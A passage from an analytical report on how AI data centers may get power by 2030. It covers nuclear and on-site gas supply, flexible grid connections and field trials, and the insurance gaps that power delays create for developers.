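| Companies | Reactors | Money invested | Power purchase or plan | Target date |
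|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and X-energy | New SMRs | Amazon led a funding round of about $500 million | Aim of more than 5 GW | 2039 |
| Google and Kairos Power | New SMRs | Undisclosed | Up to 500 MW | First reactor in 2030, all by 2035 |
| Meta and TerraPower | New Natrium reactors | Development funding, amount undisclosed | 690 MW from two reactors, with rights to six more | First in 2032 |
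| Meta and Oklo | New SMRs in Ohio | Advance payment, amount undisclosed | 1.2 GW | First phase in 2030 |
| Switch and Oklo | New SMRs | None announced | Nonbinding framework for up to 12 GW | 2044 |
| Microsoft and Constellation | Restart at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania | None by Microsoft | 835 MW for 20 years | 2027 |
| Google and NextEra | Restart at Duane Arnold, Iowa | Undisclosed | 615 MW for 25 years | 2029 |
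| Meta and Constellation | Operating plant at Clinton, Illinois | None announced | 1.1 GW for 20 years | 2027 |

Very little of this is money already spent. Amazon's $500 million round, the largest disclosed investment in the table, included other investors, and the same sum would pay for only 250 to 300 MW of gas engines. Most of the other entries commit a technology company to buy electricity if someone else builds the reactor, so the company pays little if the project fails. A reactor developer can still use that commitment to borrow money. The Switch framework doesn't require a purchase, but its 12 GW would make up 40% of S&P Global's total if the firm counted it.

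Buying power from a working reactor doesn't add any supply. When Meta buys the output of the Clinton plant, the reactor keeps running as before and other customers have to find their electricity elsewhere. But such a deal can keep an unprofitable reactor open, which matters when the grid is short of firm capacity.

Restarts can add power sooner than SMRs because the building, cooling system and grid connection already exist, although the owner has to inspect and repair the equipment, train operators and regain the NRC's approval. Besides the two plants in the table, Holtec has been working to restart the Palisades plant in Michigan, which has a capacity of about 800 MW and is contracted to rural electricity cooperatives. Together the three would provide about 2.25 GW. The rating agency Moody's has a similar estimate, expecting restarts to supply less than 5% of the 45 GW of new generation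 that data centers will need through 2030, according to The Straits Times' *America’s AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows* (2026). Few other closed US reactors are in good enough condition to reopen, so restarts can't expand much.

S&P Global says the companies are buying power from existing or reopening plants now and investing in SMRs for the long term, which fits the SMRs' target dates. If Kairos and Oklo both meet their 2030 targets, a few hundred megawatts of SMR power could be running by the end of 2030. But first-of-a-kind reactors usually finish late, so the amount is more likely to be close to zero.

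Even some reactor developers don't claim that their product can fill the gap alone. Simon Irish, who runs the SMR company Terrestrial Energy, argues in a Utility Dive opinion article, *The grid will fall short of AI’s power needs* (2026), that no single source is fast, firm and large enough.

### How much of the 110 gigawatts could arrive by 2030

Restarted reactors sell their output through the grid, so they don't count toward Howden's 110 GW, and small modular reactors will contribute almost nothing by 2030. Nearly all of the 110 GW would therefore have to come from on-site gas, with some solar and batteries.

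S&P Global, cited by Rabobank, forecasts that developers will have 22 to 32 GW of on-site generation in place by 2030, allowing for permits, equipment orders and fuel contracts. In June, S&P Global expected on-site power to meet about a quarter of new data center demand by 2030. It also forecast that US data center capacity would grow by about 90 GW from March 2026. A quarter of that growth is about 22 GW, the bottom of the range.

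Moody's estimate is lower, partly because it started from a lower forecast of data center demand. It expects on-site projects to make up about 30% of its 45 GW, or 13.5 GW. S&P Global's June figure is higher, at about 50 GW over the next five years, but that period runs into 2031 and the figure is the plants' maximum capacity.

Usable power is lower than maximum capacity because some of the generators are spares. With the 43% margin in the 500 MW example, 22 GW of generators would reliably supply about 15 GW. With a 10% margin, 32 GW would supply 29 GW. On-site plants could therefore provide about 15 to 29 GW of the power data centers need in 2030, or 14% to 26% of Howden's 110 GW. Even the full 50 GW would supply at most about 45 GW, less than half of the 110 GW.

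Manufacturing capacity is one reason the total can't rise much further. The Jefferies forecast implies that makers of on-site equipment will produce about 125 GW worldwide from 2026 through 2029, if output grows steadily. US data centers would have to buy nearly all of that, 121 GW, to get 110 GW of usable power with a 10% margin. They would compete for the same engines with buyers in other countries and with US factories, hospitals and oil fields. Large turbines could add to the supply, but customers had already booked most of them.

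Howden was right to call 110 GW unlikely. A reasonable central estimate is 20 to 25 GW of usable on-site power by 2030, nearly all from gas. The total could be higher if developers accept less reliable power for training, since they could then run their spare generators. If demand for AI weakens, the total will probably be lower. Jefferies expects on-site projects to suffer first in that case, because their power costs more than the grid's and developers build them mainly to save time.

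## Using spare room on the existing grid

On-site plants will probably supply only 20 to 25 GW of data centers' power by 2030, so most of the growth still depends on the grid. That growth is more feasible than comparing 19% with 2% suggests, because customers leave much of the grid's capacity unused in most hours. Utilities build for the few hours when demand peaks, usually on very hot afternoons or very cold mornings. A data center that uses less grid power in those hours could connect without waiting for a new power plant. The industry calls this flexible demand, meaning electricity use that a data center can cut, shift or cover from its own batteries or generators when the grid is short of power.

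### How a 100-megawatt site could fit in

Suppose a region has enough plants and reserves to serve a peak of 10,000 MW. Existing customers' demand reaches that level in one hour of the year and stays below 9,900 MW in all but a few dozen hours. A new 100 MW data center that never cut its use would raise the peak to 10,100 MW, and the region would need more capacity. A flexible data center could run at full power whenever existing customers' demand was below 9,900 MW. It would cut its use by 50 MW when their demand reached 9,950 MW, and by the full 100 MW in the peak hour.

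Running at full power all year, the site would use 876,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), so giving up 0.25% would mean losing 2,190 MWh. Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026) point out in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* that the same percentage can describe very different obligations. It could mean one complete shutdown of 22 hours, or a cut of 12.5 MW for 175 hours. Almost any data center could manage the partial cut, but many would refuse the shutdown.

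### The Duke University study

The best-known estimate of this spare room comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025). The study is based on hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the organizations that keep supply and demand equal in their areas. These 22 serve 95% of US peak demand. On average, their demand was 53% of its peak.

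The researchers treated each area's highest summer and winter demand in those nine years as the most its system could serve in that season. They then added a constant block of new demand to every hour and counted how much energy exceeded the limit. They enlarged the block until the new customers would have to give up a chosen share of their yearly energy. The last column of the table applies each share to the 100 MW site.

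| Share of energy given up | New demand the grid could take | Hours with a cut each year | Average length of a cut | Energy lost by a 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours | 2,190 MWh |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours | 4,380 MWh |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours | 8,760 MWh |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours | 43,800 MWh |

In every row, the average cut is about a quarter of the site's power. At the 0.25% level, the site would keep at least half its power in 73 of the 85 hours.

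Norris and colleagues did not model transmission. They warned that a new data center could stay within a region's total limit and still overload a nearby line, so their totals don't measure how much utilities could connect without building anything. They also ignored limits on how power plants operate. A grid that once met a record peak on a sunny afternoon can't necessarily serve as much on a windless winter evening, and owners often shut plants for maintenance in spring and fall. But the method also doesn't count reserves that planners hold above the highest past peak, so it may understate the spare room in some areas.

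The study found room for 18 GW in PJM and 10 GW in ERCOT at the 0.5% level. The 18 GW would cover more than half of the 30 GW that PJM expects data centers to add to its peak by 2030. The 10 GW would be about 2% of the 474 GW waiting to connect in Texas.

### A second estimate and deeper cuts

Johnson and colleagues tested the idea in November 2026 with a model from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works with utilities. The model divides the country into 16 regions and calculates how to run power plants, batteries and the lines between regions in each hour. They kept the plants and batteries at 2024 levels and had the model place new demand wherever it would need the fewest cuts. They priced cuts at $100,000 per MWh so that the model would use them only as a last resort.

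The two studies agree closely on total energy. Johnson and colleagues found that customers would give up 0.5% of their energy with 100 GW of new demand, and the Duke figure for the same 0.5% is 98 GW. Johnson and colleagues also reported how deep the cuts would be. The hours and lengths in the table are averages across regions.

| New demand | Energy given up | Hours with a cut | Hours with a cut of more than half | Longest cut | Regions with a cut above 90% |
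|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | Under 0.1% | 2 | Under 1 | 2 hours | 7 of 16 |
| 50 GW | Under 0.1% | 16 | 4 | 5 hours | 14 of 16 |
| 75 GW | 0.2% | 62 | 11 | 8 hours | 14 of 16 |
| 100 GW | 0.5% | 146 | 26 | 13 hours | 15 of 16 |
| 150 GW | 1.5% | 459 | 82 | 26 hours | 15 of 16 |

The deep cuts are consistent with the Duke study, which stressed how mild most cuts would be. In the 10,000 MW example, the data center gives up little grid power in most of the tight hours and all of it in the worst one. But a data center has to plan for the worst hour. If it can reduce computing by only a quarter, it needs another power source for the remaining three quarters, even if it uses that source for only a few hours a year.

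Location matters just as much. When Johnson and colleagues placed 49 GW of new demand where the model showed spare capacity, no region had to give up more than 0.1% of its data centers' energy. When they placed it where developers have announced projects, six regions exceeded that limit. The South Atlantic, which includes Virginia, exceeded it by the most. Developers plan about 13 GW there, compared with less than 4 GW in the first placement. Data centers in the region would have to cut their use in more than 550 hours a year and give up about 2% of their energy.

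Johnson and colleagues call their results upper bounds because they left out transmission within regions, growth in other customers' demand, and weather worse than that of 2024. But they also assumed that every region had exactly the reserves it needed in 2024, so a region with more plants than it needed would have more room than they found.

They judged that practical limits bring the national total to about half the 100 GW promoted by the AI Energy Management Alliance. Google, Nvidia and the software company Emerald AI launched the alliance in September with 18 members, according to *Data centers can be good citizens* (Sivaram, 2026).

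Either estimate would substantially change Howden's calculation. Data centers drew about 52 GW from the grid in 2024, according to S&P Global. Adding 50 GW of flexible demand would bring their grid use to 102 GW and reduce Howden's estimate of off-grid need from 110 GW to about 88 GW. Adding the Duke study's 76 GW would reduce it to about 62 GW. These figures exclude new power plants, which would leave more room on the grid, and growth in other customers' demand, which would leave less.

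### Delaying work, moving it and using batteries

In *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, Parker (2026) lists shifting computing work, discharging batteries and running paired generators among the ways a data center can draw less power from the grid. Training an AI model is the easiest work to delay. An operator can slow the chips by lowering their power limit, give a job fewer chips, or save its progress and pause it. The operator can also send work to another site where the grid has spare capacity. A site can also move some of its cooling from the evening peak to midday.

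A data center can reduce its computing with little new equipment. *Shift or curtail?* (2026), a study of the value of flexibility on different grids, found that simple cuts are the cheapest method but that a data center can give up only a limited amount of power.

Batteries can cover the rest if the cuts are short. With 50 GW of new demand, the longest cut in any region of Johnson and colleagues' model was eight hours. A 100 MW site would need an 800 MWh battery to get through that without reducing its computing, or 600 MWh if it first cut its power use by a quarter. The battery could recharge overnight. At 100 GW, the longest cut in one region was 43 hours. The battery would need to be more than five times as large, and few companies would buy one that size for an event that might happen once a year.

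Batteries elsewhere on the grid also help. In the model, the country could take the first 10 GW of new demand without cuts, mostly because grid batteries in Texas, California and the Mountain-South region could save more of their energy for the tightest hour. The batteries ran short of energy as the researchers added more demand.

Most data centers already have backup generators, usually diesel, that can power the site during a blackout. Where air permits allow it, running them for a few more hours a year would be the cheapest way to sharply reduce the power a site draws from the grid without stopping work.

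### Field trials in 2025 and 2026

Emerald AI sells software that adjusts a data center's computing in response to signals from the grid. In May 2025 it ran a trial on 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data center in Phoenix, with Nvidia, EPRI and a local utility. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues reported in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) that the software cut the cluster's power by 25% on two days of high demand and held it there for three hours each time. It lowered and restored power over 15 minutes.

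The team sorted jobs into four groups by how much slowing the user would accept: none, up to 10%, up to 25% or up to 50% over three to six hours. In 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within its limit. In one of the four mixes of work, 14 of the 32 machines ran jobs that couldn't be slowed. If all the machines used similar power, cutting the total by 25% with that mix would require cutting the other 18 machines' power by about 44%.

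*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, five-day trial in London that tested faster and longer cuts in power use. The trial used a 130-kilowatt cluster of 96 newer Nvidia chips. EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent the cluster requests, some without warning. The software had no advance information about when jobs would start or finish. In a replay of a 2019 power failure, it cut the cluster's power use by about 30% within 40 seconds. It also held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed while the software slowed or delayed the others.

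The same team tested moving work from Ashburn, Virginia, to Chicago. They limited the power of 80 chips in Ashburn for three hours, and a traffic controller sent about 10% of the requests to an identical cluster in Chicago. A testing tool generated the requests, so no real customers were affected. Replies from Ashburn took about 30 milliseconds longer to begin, too little for most users to notice. Chicago's power use rose by 3.1 kilowatts, so this method helps only when the receiving grid has room.

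These results are encouraging, but the London cluster was less than a thousandth the size of a 200 MW data center, and most of the researchers work for the company selling the software. The cuts were also much smaller than the 90% or more that most regions would need in their worst hour. Norris and colleagues noted that Google has reduced non-urgent computing at larger data centers in Oregon, Nebraska and the Southeast when their grids were under stress, but they gave no amounts.

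### Flexible connections on offer

Southwest Power Pool (SPP) offers one of the clearest US examples, an interruptible service for customers waiting for a permanent supply. Normally, SPP requires a customer to line up enough generation to cover its demand, and that generation may need grid upgrades that take years. Under the new service, a data center can use whatever transmission capacity is available in the meantime, if it agrees to cuts in its supply during grid emergencies. FERC has approved the plan, Utility Dive reported. SPP had asked to start on July 1, according to White & Case's *FERC approves SPP consolidated generator interconnection and transmission planning process*.

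The service is too new to have connected much. When FERC approved a related study process in January, large customers had applied to connect 26 GW to SPP's grid, including about 9 GW for data centers, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Approves SPP's New Provisional Load Process* (2026). These figures cover requests for any kind of connection, flexible or not, rather than connections in use. The data centers' 9 GW is close to the 10 GW that the Duke study found SPP could take with cuts of 0.5%.

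Other offers are smaller or less settled. The California utility PG&E has a pilot called Flex Connect, which gives large customers faster access if they reduce their use when the local system is constrained. *400 wind projects stuck at DOD* (Utility Dive, 2026) reports that California regulators told PG&E and two other utilities in October to consider flexible demand "more explicitly". In Texas, a 2025 law requires large customers to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them remotely, and to cut their use in emergencies. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) reports that Texas regulators applied a similar condition in July when they approved a data center beside a wind farm.

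No national count of data centers with flexible connections appears to exist. The nearest figure comes from Texas, where Norris and colleagues found more than 750 MW of "data mining load" registered to adjust its power use on ERCOT's instructions. Most of that is probably cryptocurrency mining. Miners can stop at any time without upsetting a customer, so they have far less to lose by switching off than AI companies do. One mining company cut its use by up to 95% at peak times and in one month earned more from ERCOT's programs than from mining Bitcoin.

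Adoption may stay slow while each region sets its own terms. Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, found that technology companies and utilities both wanted such deals but were still looking for common operating guidelines. Five months later, Allsup (2026), in *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for*, described the rules as more fractured than ever.

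### Idle chips, constant service and emissions

Accepting a flexible connection now would lose a data center far less revenue than waiting for a permanent one, even though AI chips are expensive and owners want to run them all the time. A 100 MW site would bring in $1 billion to $1.2 billion a year at the revenue Pandey and colleagues estimated for AI cloud computing. Giving up 0.25% of its computing would cost $2.5 million to $3 million a year. Even the 2% cut in the South Atlantic would cost $20 million to $24 million, so starting a year earlier would bring in about as much revenue as 50 years of cuts would lose. A company that already has a permanent connection has much less reason to volunteer for cuts. Norris and colleagues found that payments for reducing demand have usually been too low to interest data centers.

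Customers who need constant service are harder to accommodate. Norris and colleagues cite an EPRI estimate that answering users' requests accounts for 60% of an AI model's yearly electricity use and training for about 30%. The Phoenix team did not slow live services, and acknowledged some customers won't accept slowing at a single site. Moving requests elsewhere worked in the Ashburn test, but only on a small scale. The owner of a leased data center may not control its tenants' computing at all. Such sites would have to rely on batteries or generators.

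Regulators restrict how often data centers can run diesel generators because they pollute the air. The total fuel use would be small. If 50 GW of new data centers used generators for 0.1% of their energy, the generators would produce about 438,000 MWh a year. Even at a tonne of carbon dioxide per MWh, that is under half a million tonnes, compared with the 345 million tonnes that BloombergNEF estimated for all the announced on-site gas plants. Local air pollution could be a bigger concern, because many diesel engines might run at once on hot days when the air is already bad.

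The existing power plants would add more carbon dioxide than the backup generators. In Johnson and colleagues' model, as in Rhodium Group's, old coal and gas plants generated more power to supply the new data centers. Allowing developers to build new plants made the added electricity up to 24% less carbon-intensive. Flexible demand can get a data center connected sooner, but relying on it for years would lead to higher emissions than building new plants.

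### Local bottlenecks and sudden swings

Flexible demand can help with a local transmission bottleneck if the line overloads only occasionally. For example, a data center might have to cut its use only after another line or a power plant fails. Flexibility can't help much if the line is full every day, and it can't replace a substation that hasn't been built. Johnson and colleagues cite an earlier EPRI study which found that transmission bottlenecks significantly reduce the spare room. Neither national estimate accounts for these bottlenecks, which is the best reason to treat even 50 GW as optimistic.

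Grid operators also worry about data centers that change their demand too quickly. A sudden drop can be as dangerous as a sudden rise, because it leaves power plants producing more than customers use. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes how data centers in PJM's region dropped 3 GW of demand within seconds in 2026. Savalia compares this with an event that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation investigated in 2024, and expects mandatory rules on how data centers ride through such disturbances.

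A planned cut is safer because the operator knows its size and timing, but it still has to be gradual. If a 500 MW campus copied the London cluster's 30% cut in 40 seconds, its demand would fall by 225 MW a minute, more than ten times SPP's limit of 20 MW a minute. A 25% cut over 15 minutes, as in Phoenix, would be about 8 MW a minute. The Phoenix utilities also required the cluster to stay below its earlier power level when the event ended, so delayed jobs didn't all restart at once and create a new peak.

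## How power shortages change data center insurance

Even with flexible connections and on-site plants, many data centers will open late because they lack power. Their owners will lose income, but most business insurance pays only after physical damage. Lisay reported that power constraints are creating gaps in cover. Such lost income is probably one of the gaps Howden had in mind, because her article's keywords include "non-damage business interruption", which means loss of income without physical damage to the insured property.

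Gallagher, a rival broker, gives a fuller list in *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). It warns that some power interruption policies pay nothing unless the insured site is damaged. It also warns of gaps in coverage when a utility, another company's generator or the line in between fails.

Comprehensive insurance is a prerequisite for financing many large AI projects, according to Allianz Commercial's *Data center boom ushers in a new era of infrastructure risks* (2026).

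### A building that gets power two years late

Suppose a developer spends $1.2 billion on a 100 MW data center and has agreed to lease it to an AI company for $15 million a month. The builders finish on time, with no fire, flood or equipment breakdown, but the utility connects the site two years late. The developer loses $360 million in rent, partly offset by savings on running costs, and still owes interest on its loans. These amounts and the policy terms that follow are illustrative, and real policies vary widely.

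Construction cover, also called builder's risk, pays to repair damage to the building and materials while work is under way. It pays nothing for a power shortage that causes no such damage.

Delay in start-up cover pays for income lost when a project opens late, but normally only if damage covered by the construction policy caused the delay. It therefore normally doesn't pay when a project is late because the utility was slow to supply power.

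Business interruption cover doesn't help here because it replaces income that an operating business loses after damage, and this site has never operated. Many policies include contingent business interruption cover, which applies to damage at a supplier's property, but the utility's substation is unfinished rather than damaged. Insurers also tend to cap this extension well below the main limit. With a cap of $25 million, even a valid claim would replace less than two months' rent.

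Non-damage cover could pay if the developer bought it before the delay became likely and the policy names a late connection as an insured event. With a six-month waiting period and a $50 million limit, the developer would collect the full $50 million, or 14% of the lost rent.

Insurers have good reason to keep such limits low. If half of the insured projects each claimed $50 million, the insurer would have to charge every insured project $25 million just to pay the claims. Marsh expects at least half of projects to be delayed, although many of the delays would be too short for a claim. One slow utility can also delay a dozen projects at once, so an insurer can't assume the losses are independent.

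The result is very different if the utility is on time but the site's main transformer burns during testing. Allianz Commercial's *Q&A* (2026) gives lead times of up to 50 weeks for a replacement. If it took the full 50 weeks, delay in start-up cover would pay for 290 days of lost rent after a 60-day waiting period.

| Cover | Connection two years late, no damage | Transformer burns, 50-week delay |
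|---|---|---|
| Construction | Nothing | Cost of the transformer and repairs |
| Delay in start-up | Nothing | About $143 million |
| Business interruption | Nothing | Nothing, because the site hasn't opened |
| Non-damage | $50 million if the policy names late connection | Nothing, because the cause was damage |

A power shortage can also reduce the value of cover that the developer has already bought. If the transformer burns during a two-year wait for grid power, its replacement will arrive long before the site is connected. The insurer can then argue that the fire did not delay the data center's opening, and refuse to pay for lost rent.

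The developer will struggle to recover the money elsewhere, because the builder met its deadline and owes nothing, and utilities' terms usually limit their liability for delays. The tenant may have a right to leave. Lockton's *Managing the risks of data centre projects* notes that an event entitling a tenant to relief may also let it renegotiate the lease.

Shortages of electrical equipment can also leave developers underinsured, because they often buy transformers and switchgear months early and keep them in someone else's warehouse. Gallagher's Stuart Freeman said that a construction policy on a major project might cover only $10 million to $20 million of equipment stored off site. On one data center project, the developer had $130 million of equipment in storage, and the broker had to get the policy changed.

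### What on-site power adds

A developer can avoid much of the wait by building its own power plant, but it then takes on risks that a utility would otherwise carry. Ted Way of Gallagher calls such developments "two construction projects in one". Insurers usually treat power plants and data centers as separate classes of property, so a site that combines them is harder to insure.

If a generator breaks down, insurance payments may end before a replacement arrives. Business interruption policies commonly cover only 12 to 24 months of lost income, while the wait for a large turbine is 36 to 84 months. A site with spare units could keep running, and small engines are easier to replace, which is another argument for using many of them.

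Loss of fuel is harder to insure. A freeze that stops gas production, as in Texas in 2021, could shut down every generator on a site without damaging any of them. The owner would have the same problem as the developer with the late connection. If the gas stopped because a pipeline exploded, contingent cover might pay, up to its cap.

Battery fires cause physical damage, so ordinary policies are more likely to cover them, but the fires can be large. Lithium-ion batteries can go into thermal runaway, a self-sustaining fire that is difficult to control, and operators increasingly put them in or near server rooms. Allianz Commercial warns that fire suppression systems can also damage electronics, for example when they go off by accident.

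The company building the power plant may also go bankrupt. *Data center insurance's next challenges* (Snape, 2026) reports that Joe Peiser, a senior executive at the broker Aon, named contractor credit as one of the industry's next problems, along with business interruption and power. Property insurance won't pay to hire another contractor, so an owner would need a surety bond, whose issuer pays if the contractor fails to finish the work.

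A separate company may own the plant and sell its output to the data center next door. If the plant fails, the data center's operator will want compensation, but the plant's owner can't afford to promise much. A 100 MW AI site brings in about $3 million a day by Pandey and colleagues' revenue estimate, while the electricity it uses costs $240,000 to $400,000 a day at Rabobank's prices for on-site gas. A supplier that accepted full liability would risk owing roughly ten days' sales for every day of failure. Power contracts therefore tend to cap these payments, and liability insurance for power companies often excludes failure to supply.

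A data center's contracts with customers usually set a minimum level of service and require credits or refunds if the data center falls short. Gallagher adds that a site with its own generation could face lawsuits for starting wildfires, as utilities already do.

The hardest losses to insure spread between the power plant and the computers. Lockton stresses the case of a data center that loses income because a separate but connected power source is damaged. If another company owns the plant, that company's insurer pays for the repairs, but the data center needs a policy that specifically covers damage at the plant to recover its lost income. If one company owns both and insures them together, the insurer faces a much larger claim. A gas plant for a 100 MW site costs about $250 million at typical engine prices, and the site would lose more than that in revenue after about 12 weeks without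 power.

Combining grid power, generators and batteries gives a site more ways to keep running, but also more equipment that can fail together. Gallagher points to substations and switch rooms, where one fault can cut off several sources at once. For example, a fire in a site's only switch room could cut off all its power, even if the site has ten generators.

The computers' own power use can also cause damage. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* that demand at AI data centers can swing so sharply that batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out much sooner than expected. Shannon Miller, who founded the generator company Mainspring Energy, told Malik that half the demand of a gigawatt site can come and go every few seconds.

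Insurers may not pay for much of this damage. Property and equipment breakdown policies generally exclude wear and tear, so if swings wear out a battery in three years, its owner would probably have to pay for a new one. A dispute is more likely if a worn part fails suddenly and starts a fire. According to Insurance Journal's *AM Best* (2026), the rating agency AM Best expects claims disputes to be a major factor in data center losses and warns that replacement parts may be hard to find.

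### Evidence on losses

The best figures on claims come from Allianz Commercial, which analyzed about €700 million ($800 million) of data center losses across the insurance industry. Fire accounted for well over half of the cost. Natural catastrophes came second, deliberate acts such as crime and cyberattacks third, and power failure fourth. Water damage caused the most claims.

Power failure ranks behind two other causes among losses not caused by fire, so it accounts for at most about €117 million, or a sixth of the total. Claims data can understate the risk of a power shortage because they include only insured losses, and a data center that waits two years for grid power would usually have no claim to make.

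Even so, power problems have led to large claims. In one case, power disturbances delayed the opening of a very large data center and caused a loss of $50 million to $100 million. Delay in start-up insurance normally pays only if there is damage, so the disturbances presumably damaged equipment.

Lost income is often the most expensive part of a claim. Business interruption accounted for more of the cost of the claims Allianz Commercial studied than any other type of cover. Lockton similarly found that interruption often costs more than physical damage, even in minor incidents, according to Reinsurance News. Long replacement times help explain this. Switchgear can take up to 80 weeks to arrive, so a fault in one inexpensive cabinet could close part of a site for a year and a half.

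Data center incidents seem to be becoming more common. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* takes its count from the Energy Incident Register. The count combines fires with power failures, so it doesn't show which has increased more. Depending on how the register defines a failure, a brief loss of one power supply could count the same as a shutdown of a whole campus.

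The number of data centers has grown as well. If grid power to US data centers grows by 24% this year, it will have risen by about 50% between 2024 and 2026. If the register covers a similar mix of sites, that growth would explain roughly half of the increase in incidents. Better reporting could explain some of the rest.

None of this experience shows what would happen if an insurer had to pay for an entire AI campus. The €700 million that Allianz Commercial analyzed is about 4% of the cost of one $20 billion campus. James Nelson, who leads Lockton's US data center practice, said the market has not yet had a catastrophic loss that fully tests its policies (Snape, 2026, *Data center buildout pushing insurers toward reinsurance and global capacity*).

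### Howden's research on concentrated risks

Howden found in September that 20 places account for around 80% of storm-hit data center floor space, which suggests one way such a loss could happen. Rosanes reported that data centers in those places earn about $16 billion a year. If storms closed them all for a month, they would lose about $1.3 billion in revenue, not counting repair costs.

Rosanes compared the $16 billion to the size of the global cyber insurance market. The comparison is misleading because people usually measure an insurance market by its premiums, which are what customers pay for cover, while the $16 billion is revenue that storms could interrupt. Insuring that revenue would cost only a fraction of it.

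The 20 places behind the 80% figure are among the country's busiest data center markets, so they would probably account for much of the affected floor space even if storms struck at random. A severe storm in the area also doesn't necessarily damage the building. But hail does threaten rooftop and other outdoor cooling equipment, and damage to external cooling systems caused another of Allianz Commercial's $50 million to $100 million losses.

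Other research supports Howden's broader point. Swiss Re's *Data centers* estimates that around 40% of US data center capacity could be in areas with a significant tornado risk, and more than a quarter in areas prone to hail. The insurer MS Amlin looked at more than 670 planned or unfinished US projects and found that 51% of them, worth about $670 billion, are in states exposed to severe storms, according to Global Reinsurance. MS Amlin's state-level measure is looser than Howden's, since a tornado damages only a narrow strip of a state.

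The search for power is adding to this risk. Rosanes cited the insurer FM's finding that 64% of the US data center capacity under construction in 2026 is outside traditional hubs such as Northern Virginia, with many projects moving to stormier inland states. One tornado could cut power to several campuses that share a power line, even if it missed all their buildings. An insurer that covered each campus separately might not notice that they shared the line.

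The March drone strikes that Howden discussed also hit an Amazon data center in Bahrain, and more strikes followed in the region. Property policies usually exclude war, so owners need separate political violence cover, which Howden sells.

### Campus values and available cover

No single insurer can afford to cover a large campus, so a broker divides the cover into layers, together called a tower. One group of insurers might pay the first $500 million of a loss, another the next $500 million, and so on. Capacity is the total that all the insurers will cover at one site.

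InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026) reported the broker Willis's estimate that insurance capacity for data centers is up to $15 billion. Nelson put it at $15 billion to $20 billion. The largest campuses are worth more than that. S&P Global Ratings estimated their value at $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Delpuech's *Boom in Hyperscale Data Centers Puts Re/Insurers to the Test* (2026).

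| Measure | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average construction value of a site in Aon's program | $1.9 billion | Snape |
| Increasingly common project size | $5–10 billion | Snape |
| Worldwide capacity for one site | $15–20 billion | Snape; InsuranceERM |
| Insurable value of a hyperscale campus | $20–30 billion | Delpuech |
| Largest proposed projects | Close to $100 billion | Snape |

A $30 billion campus with $15 billion of cover would have half its value uninsured. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) similarly estimates that up to half of a hyperscale campus's value may be uninsured. Actual placements are smaller than $15 billion. Insurance Insider's *Data centre dispatches* reported a tower of more than $2 billion for Meta last year and one of as much as $8.5 billion that Aon placed this year.

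The broker Willis, by contrast, thinks many firms may be buying more cover than their exposure justifies. Rosanes (2026), in *Over-insured data centers are a growing problem, Willis says*, reported its view that demand for cover is growing faster than proper measurement of the risk.

Both views can be right. An owner needs enough cover for the worst realistic loss, which may be much less than the value of the whole site. Suppose a $24 billion campus has six identical buildings, far enough apart that a fire can't spread between them. The owner might need $4 billion of cover for fire damage, plus cover for lost income, so $15 billion would be more than enough. But a tornado could hit several buildings, and a fire at a shared substation could stop all six. The right amount of cover therefore depends partly on how the campus gets its power.

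Chips complicate the calculations because installing them roughly doubles the value of a large AI campus, Swiss Re estimates. S&P Global Ratings expects operators to keep carrying much of the risk to their computing equipment and income themselves. A company as rich as Google can do that, but a developer that depends on borrowed money may not be able to. Peiser said outside lenders often demand more insurance than a large technology company would buy for itself.

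Insurers are wary of covering the same campus twice without realizing it. Nelson described how one insurer could cover a building for its landlord and the chips inside for a tenant. Peiser warned of a similar overlap when some buildings on a campus open while others are still under construction. This overlap is more likely when power arrives in stages, because the buildings then open over several years. McDonnell (2026), in *Data centers have an insurance problem*, lists skeptical insurers among developers' latest problems, along with equipment shortages and permitting delays.

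Brokers are responding with larger insurance packages. Aon raised the limit of its data center program to $5 billion in July (Rosanes, 2026, *Aon expands data centre insurance programme to US$5bn amid capacity crunch*). Howden offers limits up to the same amount. Willard reported that Howden also proposed passing some storm risk to investors. That approach suits tornadoes better than power failures because investors can use decades of weather records to price tornado risk but have very little data about on-site power plants at AI campuses.

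Larger insurance limits won't help a developer whose power connection is late, because a policy that pays only when there is damage would pay nothing for that delay, whether its limit was $5 billion or $50 billion.

### What the brokers stand to gain

Allianz Commercial expects worldwide data center insurance premiums to grow from around $11 billion a year to more than $24 billion by 2030. Steady growth between those figures would bring in about $84 billion over five years, close to the $91 billion that Swiss Re (2026) expects from AI data centers by 2030. Brokers earn commissions or fees for arranging this cover, and a 10% commission on $91 billion would be about $9 billion.

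Howden can profit from the power shortage. It sells delay-in-start-up cover, protection against failing to meet service agreements, and parametric insurance, which pays a set amount when a measured event occurs, such as wind above a certain speed. Its brokers also oversee insurance for 275 GW of generation and storage worldwide, so it could gain business from new power plants as well as from data centers.

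Some of the firm's writing on data centers is openly promotional. Howden's *Is the surging data center demand reshaping how businesses look at environmental liability coverage?* describes the risk of contamination on old industrial land, recommends environmental insurance, and invites readers to contact a specialist. The risk is real, but the article gives little guidance on when an owner could do without the policy.

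Howden's competitors have similar interests.

| Broker | Finding | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Howden | Power constraints add up to 72 months and create gaps in cover | Sells delay, parametric and service-agreement cover |
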